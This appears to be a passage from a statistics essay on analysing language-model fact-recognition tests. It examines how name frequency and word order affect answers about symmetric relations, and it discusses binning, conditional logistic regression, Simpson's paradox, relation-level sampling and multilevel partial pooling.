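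Using the odds scale still assumes a particular relationship between a preference and the answers it produces. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* cites an argument that an interaction smaller than both main effects cannot be interpreted, because a non-linear link between the underlying process and the measured response could have produced it. As a rule of thumb, this objection does not apply when the lines for the two conditions touch or cross.

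A gap that closes or reverses does so on every scale, so Llama's change of direction on "borders with" doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The sibling lines almost touch in the most common bin, so that result depends little on the scale. The lines for "borders with" in OLMo2-13B stay apart in all three bins, so whether that gap changes may depend on the scale. Authors who claim a trend in a gap that neither closes nor reverses should name the scale in advance and report results on both scales.

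### What a bin hides

He and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical, because nobody can know the full distribution of entity frequencies in the training text. Thresholds like these put entities with 999 and 1,001 mentions in different bins, but entities with 5 and 900 mentions in the same one.

The bins are also based only on the rarer entity's frequency, while the theory concerns the imbalance between the two entities' frequencies. In the bin from 10,000 to 100,000 mentions, one fact may pair names with 101,000 and 99,000 mentions, and another may pair names with 50 million and 11,000. The theory predicts almost no gap for the first fact and a large one for the second, but the table averages them together.

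Grouping also loses information. If an effect rises in a straight line with a predictor that follows a bell curve, splitting the facts into two halves keeps about 64% of the information about the slope. Three equal groups keep about 79%, which is like discarding a fifth of the facts. Groups of unequal size usually lose more.

Where a bin edge falls can make a pattern appear or disappear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied how teaching a model one altered fact harms its answers about connected facts. They sorted about 139,000 pairs of entities by name similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

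| Name similarity | Pairs | Share of correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 38,277 | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 86,814 | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 12,759 | 39.2% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1,129 | 63.5% |

Nearly all of the rise is in the last bin, which has under 1% of the pairs. Merging the last two bins would have given a rate of 41.2% and made the jump look like a gentle slope. The correlation over all pairs is only 0.05, so a straight-line fit would not show the jump either.

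Similar effects can also get different numbers of stars when bins have unequal counts. With the question template again, OLMo2-13B's sibling gap is 3.4 points in the rarest high-to-low bin, which has 1,707 facts, and 3.0 points in the most common one, which has 744. The first gap has two stars and the second has one, but the *z* for the 0.4-point change is below 0.3, so the lost star is not good evidence that the effect weakens.

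Bins differ in more than frequency, which is the hardest problem in comparing them. Within a cell, McNemar's test compares each fact with itself, so each fact is its own control. A comparison between bins has no such control because the bins contain different facts. For "borders with", a rare entity is likely to be a small municipality, and a common one is likely to be a province or a country. Common entities also tend to get more attempts under the any-of-36 rule.

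*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. It grouped facts by co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both entities. A relation is dominant when this count is high relative to the subject's popularity, rather than the relation being one association among many. Within each co-occurrence group, models were consistently more accurate on facts with dominant relations.

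That result seems to conflict with another in the same paper. At equal co-occurrence, a dominant relation means a less popular subject. Yet for films, accuracy rose with the subject's popularity after Ni and colleagues controlled for co-occurrence and the answer's popularity, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.32. One possible reason is that co-occurrence still varies within each group, so the facts with dominant relations may also have had more shared articles. If so, the comparison loses information in the same way as any other binned analysis.

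For basketball players, the popularity of the birthplace was the strongest predictor for two of the three models tested, so the count that matters depends on the relation. In He and colleagues' data, an obscure sibling may appear in text almost only beside the famous one, while a better-known sibling may also appear in text about their own career. A gap that shrinks from bin to bin could reflect this difference in context as well as frequency.

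In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to remove one such difference. They argue that earlier tests gave rare and frequent entities different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. Their 283,000 questions each apply to two entities of the same type, such as two universities, one with many recorded relationships and one with few. All 16 models they tried did worse on the rarer entity. GPT-4o fell from 93.9% to 85.8% without worked examples. Sharing a question controls its wording, but each entity still has its own correct answer, and one answer may be easier to guess.

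### Replacing the bins with a regression

A regression can use each fact's own frequencies. Suppose that a model's odds of accepting a particular fact are *o* in the backward order and *o* × e^θ in the forward order. A forward win means that the model accepts the fact forward and rejects it backward, and a backward win is the reverse. Among discordant facts, the odds of a forward win are the forward odds divided by the backward odds:

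(*o* × e^θ)/*o* = e^θ

The fact's own difficulty, *o*, cancels out, along with any general readiness to answer "Yes". Only θ, the effect of the order, remains. McNemar's test is the special case that asks whether a single θ for the whole cell is zero. The regression lets θ vary from fact to fact:

logit P(forward wins) = relation term + β × log₁₀(subject frequency/object frequency)

This method is called conditional logistic regression, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive β means the forward order wins more often as the subject becomes more frequent relative to the object, which is what He and colleagues' theory predicts. For example, if β is 0.3 and the relation term is zero, the forward order wins 57% of discordant facts when the subject is ten times as frequent as the object, and 71% when it is a thousand times as frequent. A single test of β replaces a set of comparisons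 between bins.

The sibling relation has 3,338 facts in its three high-to-low bins. If 15% are discordant, the regression uses about 500 facts. If their frequency ratios typically vary by a factor of ten around the average, the standard error of β is about 0.09, so a true β of 0.3 would be easy to detect.

The relation term is the advantage of the recorded order when both names are equally frequent. In a symmetric relation it should be close to zero, and a value clearly different from zero would mean that something other than frequency favours the recorded order. This check works only if the data contain one copy of each link, because adding the reversed copies cancels any such advantage. Reversed copies also make the standard error of β too small.

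A straight line can miss a gap that changes direction. In the high-to-low "borders with" bins with the statement template, Llama3.1-8B's gap runs from −3.2 to +1.9 to −1.8 points, all starred. A line through these values would be nearly flat, so frequency would appear to have little effect. Replacing β × log₁₀(ratio) with a smooth curve, such as a spline (short curves joined end to end, with a penalty for sharp bends), can show where the preference rises and falls. Plotting the curve with its confidence band also shows where there are too few facts to tell.

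The regression still needs standard errors clustered by entity, and miscounted names tend to flatten its slope. Zero counts have no logarithm, so analysts can add one to every count, as He and colleagues did when they compared Dolma with Wikidata. Adding terms for the number of recorded names and for co-occurrence can adjust for some other differences between rare and common entities, but only for measured ones.

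Because the method discards each fact's difficulty, it can't convert θ into percentage points. To estimate the difference in percentage points, a researcher can score every fact +1, 0 or −1 as before and fit a second curve of the scores against the same frequency ratio. Fitting either curve requires the verdicts and name counts for individual facts.

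## Drawing one conclusion from many relations

He and colleagues draw one general conclusion about entity frequency from four relations. Any single figure for the effect's size depends on how much weight each relation gets. In the rarest high-to-low bin, with the question template, OLMo2-32B has the following gaps.

| Relation | Facts | Share of facts | Gap (points) | Extra acceptances in the forward order |
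|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinned towns | 894 | 5% | 6.6 | 59 |
| Spouse | 1,005 | 6% | 25.9 | 261 |
| Sibling | 1,707 | 10% | 11.1 | 189 |
| Borders with | 12,718 | 78% | 0.6 | 76 |

Pooling all 16,324 facts gives 585 extra acceptances, a gap of 3.6 points. Averaging the four relations' gaps gives 11.1 points. The pooled figure is lower because "borders with" accounts for 78% of the facts and has almost no gap.

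### What each average measures

The average weighted by facts describes the list as it stands. Someone who checked every fact in this bin would get 3.6 more acceptances per hundred facts by putting the frequent name first. The average weighted by relations describes a typical relation among the four, regardless of which has the most entries in the database.

Neither average describes what users would notice, because people don't ask about the relations in the same proportions as volunteers record them. A claim about use needs to weight each relation by how often users ask about it. If half of all questions concerned spouses, 30% siblings and 10% each of the other two relations, the gap would be 17 points.

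Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute face the same choice in *HiBayES* (2025), a statistical package for AI evaluations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on their 1,257 coding questions and 84% on their 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives roughly 78%, while their statistical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 65%. They describe the 78% as an overestimate, which is right if "overall" means the average of the two domains, but it is the correct score for that particular set of questions.

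Sampling can also accidentally switch the target from one to the other. Qiu sampled programming tasks by first picking software projects with equal probability. The average score was 3 to 4 points lower than the score over all 500 tasks, where large projects count for more.

Test designers can avoid the problem by giving every relation the same number of facts, which makes the two averages identical. KAMEL does this with 200 test questions per relation.

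### When the pooled figure contradicts the relations

On the same facts, Llama3.1-8B favours the forward order by 2.0 points for twinned towns, 18.3 for spouses and 19.2 for siblings, but the backward order by 4.8 points for "borders with". The average is +8.7 points over relations but −0.5 over facts, so a reader who saw only the average over facts would conclude that the model slightly favours putting the rare name first.

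Pooling can also reverse a trend across bins, because the mix of relations changes from bin to bin. From the rarest bin to the most common one, OLMo2-32B's pooled gap rises from 3.6 to 4.0 points, while the average over relations falls from 11.1 to 4.4. "Borders with" makes up 78% of the rarest bin but 47% of the most common one, so relations with larger gaps count for more in the most common bin. If that bin had the same mix as the rarest, the pooled gap would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 points.

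Pooling relations can reverse a trend that holds in every one of them. Suppose a rare bin has 1,000 spouse facts with a gap of 20 points and 9,000 border facts with a gap of 2, and a common bin has 5,000 of each with gaps of 10 and 1. From the rare bin to the common bin, the gap halves in both relations, but the pooled gap rises from 3.8 to 5.5 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooled comparisons across bins should therefore use the same mix of relations in each bin.

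### Four relations as a sample of four

If the claim is about symmetric relations in general, He and colleagues' four relations are a sample that provides four observations, one gap per relation. The gaps have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 10.8/√4 = 5.4 points. With four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side instead of about two, which gives −6 to +28 points.

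The interval depends heavily on what the average is meant to represent. If the facts are independent, the two narrower intervals in the next table are the widest consistent with the published accuracies. Clustering by entity would widen them.

| What the average describes | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts like these, in these proportions | 3.6 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| These four relations, weighted equally | 11.1 | 9.2 to 12.9 |
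| Symmetric relations in general, weighted equally | 11.1 | −6 to 28 |

Testing more facts would hardly narrow the last interval. The variance of the four gaps is about 117, of which the sampling of facts accounts for at most 4. The rest is real variation between relations, with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. Testing unlimited facts about the same four relations would reduce the standard error only from 5.4 to 5.3 points, while testing ten relations with the same spread would reduce it to 3.4.

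The interval from −6 to 28 describes the average over all such relations. A single new relation is harder to predict, and under the same assumptions its gap could lie anywhere from about −27 to +49 points. These calculations assume that the gaps are draws from a bell curve, and four values are too few to check that. A sign test avoids the assumption, but with four relations its p-value cannot fall below 0.125 even when all four agree. The test needs at least six relations to give a significant result.

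### Are the relations a sample at all?

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experimenter might find that participants read one list of words faster than another. If the test treats only the participants as a sample, a significant result shows that new participants would probably show the same difference on those words. It doesn't show that the result would hold for other words, which is usually what the experimenter claims. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman had raised the problem in 1964.

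Ignoring the sampling of words can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that when a test allows for only one source of variation, its false-positive rate can, in extreme cases, be at least ten times the intended rate. Ignoring the sampling of relations could have a similar effect. If the average gap over all symmetric relations were zero but relations varied as much as these four, a test that allowed only for the sampling of facts would give a significant average gap more than 70% of the time.

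Clark recommended a combined test, min F′, that accounts for variation across both participants and words. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which an effect is significant across participants and marginal across words, but the combined test gives a p-value of 0.195. Forster and Dickinson found that the combined test is very conservative when words differ little.

Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, reply that experimenters can often control differences between words. If they match the lists or show every word in every condition, they need no separate analysis of words. Clark's test also assumes that experimenters choose their words at random, which they rarely do.

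This reply applies only partly to relations. Pairing already cancels a relation's difficulty, but the gap still varies from relation to relation, between 0.6 and 25.9 points, and matching within relations cannot remove that variation.

The stronger argument for treating the relations as fixed is that they were not chosen at random. Six symmetric relations had more than 10,000 facts in Wikidata5M, and He and colleagues kept the four with enough pairs of frequent and rare names. Those four may be most of the large symmetric relations in the database. If they were a random draw from the six, the finite-population correction would shrink the interval to about 1 to 21 points, which excludes zero. But He and colleagues selected them for having enough pairs, and the general claim about how training text shapes models covers more than six relations.

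Messing's rule is to ask what the conclusion covers. Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random because the conclusion should extend to others that a tester might have used, and treats models as fixed because testers choose them deliberately. By this rule, a test of the claim "OLMo2-32B favours the forward order for spouses" doesn't need to account for variation across relations. A test of "language models recognise facts better when the frequent entity comes first" does need to, because that claim covers relations beyond those tested.

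Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They separate benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In a knowledge test, "similar questions" could mean either more facts about the same relations or facts about new ones.

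### A multilevel model

A multilevel model treats each relation as partly distinct and partly an example of a wider group. For a single bin and a single language model, it has the form

observed gap = overall effect + relation effect + sampling error

The relation effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, τ, that the analyst estimates from the data. The sampling error has the cell's standard error, SE. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends such models over separate tests by participant and by word, because one model can account for both kinds of variation.

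The model's estimate for one relation is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × (the cell's own gap) + (1 − *w*) × (overall effect), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

This is partial pooling. If a cell has many facts, SE is small and *w* is close to 1, so the estimate stays near the cell's own gap. The estimate for a small, noisy cell moves towards the overall effect. When τ is zero, every relation gets the same estimate, and when τ is very large, each keeps its own.

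The next table applies the formula to OLMo2-32B's rarest bin, with τ = 10.6 points and the largest standard errors that the accuracies allow. The overall effect is 10.8 points, slightly below the simple average because noisier cells get slightly less weight. The last row assumes that the spouse cell has the same accuracies but only 100 facts, and keeps τ and the overall effect unchanged.

| Cell | Facts | Largest SE | Own gap | Weight *w* | Partially pooled gap |
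|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinned towns | 894 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Spouse | 1,005 | 2.8 | 25.9 | 0.94 | 24.9 |
| Sibling | 1,707 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 0.97 | 11.1 |
| Borders with | 12,718 | 0.5 | 0.6 | over 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Spouse, 100 facts | 100 | 8.8 | 25.9 | 0.59 | 19.8 |

With 100 facts, partial pooling would shrink the spouse gap by six points. With the actual 1,005, it shrinks the gap by one point and leaves the "borders with" gap unchanged. In tables with about a thousand facts per cell and large differences between relations, partial pooling therefore changes the individual gaps very little. It is mainly useful there for estimating the overall effect with a realistic standard error.

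*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items in nine subtests, and its model gives each subtest and each item its own baseline difficulty. The equivalent for He and colleagues' data would give each relation its own accuracy. If that were the only relation term, the model would assume that every relation has the same gap in log-odds, and the standard error of the average gap would again be far too small. The model therefore also needs a term that lets the gap vary by relation.

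A full model of the table would also need terms for the bin, the template and the language model. It should include frequency as a predictor, so that it shrinks each cell's estimate towards a trend instead of a common mean. Shrinking OLMo2-32B's three sibling gaps towards one average, for example, would flatten a decline that is probably real.

In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues used this approach to compare two classifiers on many data sets at once. Their model had lower estimation error than separate averages for each data set, and it gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related model to split the variation in leaderboard scores among benchmarks, model architectures, contributors and deployment choices.

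### Whether partial pooling replaces corrections for many tests

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model removes most of the need for corrections such as Bonferroni's. They assume that true effects are almost never exactly zero, so they worry about estimates with the wrong sign or a badly exaggerated size, which are most common where estimates are noisy. Partial pooling moves noisy estimates closer together, so fewer comparisons between groups reach significance by chance, whereas a classical correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals.

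For two groups with the same standard error, pooling multiplies the *z* of their difference by 1/√(1 + SE²/τ²). If the real differences between groups are as large as the noise (τ = SE), *z* falls by 29%. If the real differences are much larger than the noise, *z* hardly changes. Bonferroni's threshold depends only on the number of tests, so it is just as strict when the groups clearly differ.

Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in simulations modelled on a study of coaching for a college entrance test in eight schools. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a true effect for each school, added noise and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

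| Spread of true effects (test points) | Analysis | Comparisons that were significant | Significant comparisons with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of runs, against 5% for the multilevel model. A drawback of the multilevel model is that it supports far fewer claims. But in another example, average mathematics scores by US state, the true differences were large, and the multilevel model supported more claims than a correction for the false discovery rate.

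Luettgau and colleagues adopt this view and list not having to adjust for multiple tests as an advantage of their package. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits multilevel models with a separate baseline for each prompt but still corrects its main tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. The two choices are compatible because its multilevel models don't treat the tested effects, such as the effect of letting a language model search, as draws from a common distribution, so pooling doesn't protect them.

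According to Gelman et al., partial pooling is also limited to groups that are exchangeable, meaning that nobody knows in advance which group should have the larger effect. They warn against treating a design with 5 outcomes, 3 treatments, 2 sexes and 4 racial groups as 120 interchangeable cells. The 224 tests in He et al. have the same kind of structure, and the paper's theory predicts larger gaps in the rarer bins and none between frequent entities.

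The model also needs a good estimate of τ, and four relations are too few to provide one. A standard 95% interval for the spread of the four gaps runs from about 6 to 40 points, so any prior assumption about τ has a large influence. In the two-domain example from Luettgau and colleagues, the prior gives little probability to a spread above 0.2 on the log-odds scale, though the two domains are 1.8 apart. Thousands of questions give a precise score for each domain, but two domains are too few to correct the assumed spread, so the interval around the overall score depends partly on the prior.

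A tester with only four relations could estimate τ from an older test with dozens, if the older test measured the same kind of gap. Qiu did something similar with software projects, using ten public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much results vary between projects. The estimate predicted within 3% how much the typical result among 119 other submissions would vary when the tasks came from two, four or eight projects.

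A further objection is that partial pooling moves a cell's estimate towards the overall effect, not towards zero. If a small cell has an observed gap of zero and a standard error of 5 points, and the overall effect is 10.8, its estimate becomes 2.0 points with τ = 10.6 and 5.4 points with τ = 5. This is sensible if the relation resembles the others, but it can create an apparent effect in a relation that has none. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding false positives would still want a correction.

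Gelman and colleagues accept classical corrections where true effects are close to zero. They discuss a report that very attractive parents have more daughters (p = 0.015). The data allowed about 20 such comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025, and real differences in sex ratio are usually under one percentage point. The tests by He and colleagues on pairs of frequent entities may be a similar case, because links recorded in both directions force the gaps towards zero. Arawjo keeps evalstats within the classical framework but acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals supports Bayesian methods. Arawjo considers reporting no uncertainty far riskier than either approach.

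### Agreement in direction across models

Several language models answered the same questions, so a reader can also check whether a relation's gap has the same sign in all of them. This check requires no statistical model of the data. The next table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the rarest high-to-low bin with the question template.

| Relation | OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-13B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
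|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinned towns | +6.6 (***) | +1.7 (**) | +2.0 (NS) | +1.8 (NS) |
| Spouse | +25.9 (***) | +19.1 (***) | +18.3 (***) | +9.9 (***) |
| Sibling | +11.1 (***) | +3.4 (**) | +19.2 (***) | +13.3 (***) |
| Borders with | +0.6 (NS) | +0.9 (***) | −4.8 (***) | −0.9 (***) |
| Average over relations | +11.1 | +6.3 | +8.7 | +6.0 |
| Average over facts | +3.6 | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

The spouse relation has a positive gap in all four models. The frequent name also did better in all 48 spouse tests that paired a frequent entity with a rarer one, across bins, settings and templates, and the difference was significant in 46 of them. The "borders with" cell has three stars in three of the four models, but the gap is positive in one of those models and negative in the other two.

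If the published standard errors are right, this disagreement between models is unlikely to be noise, because OLMo2-13B and Llama have significant gaps in opposite directions. The models also split the same way with the statement template, where the gaps for the same cell are +0.6, +0.5, −3.2 and −6.2 points, in the order of the table. Both OLMo models lean forward, and the other two lean backward. The frequency counts come from Dolma, which may describe the training text of Llama and Qwen poorly. But if that caused the disagreement, it would still be unclear why those two models follow the predicted pattern on spouses and siblings.

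Agreement among four models is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all four would agree one time in eight. All four were tested on the same facts and templates, and the two OLMo models come from one developer and share much of their training text. Agreement helps rule out a quirk of one model, but an error in the facts or wording could bias all four results in the same direction.

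Adding models doesn't make up for having few relations either. Averaged over the four models, the gap is +3.0 points for twinned towns, +18.3 for spouses, +11.8 for siblings and −1.1 for "borders with". The mean of these is 8.0 points, but the 95% interval for relations in general still runs from about −6 to +22.
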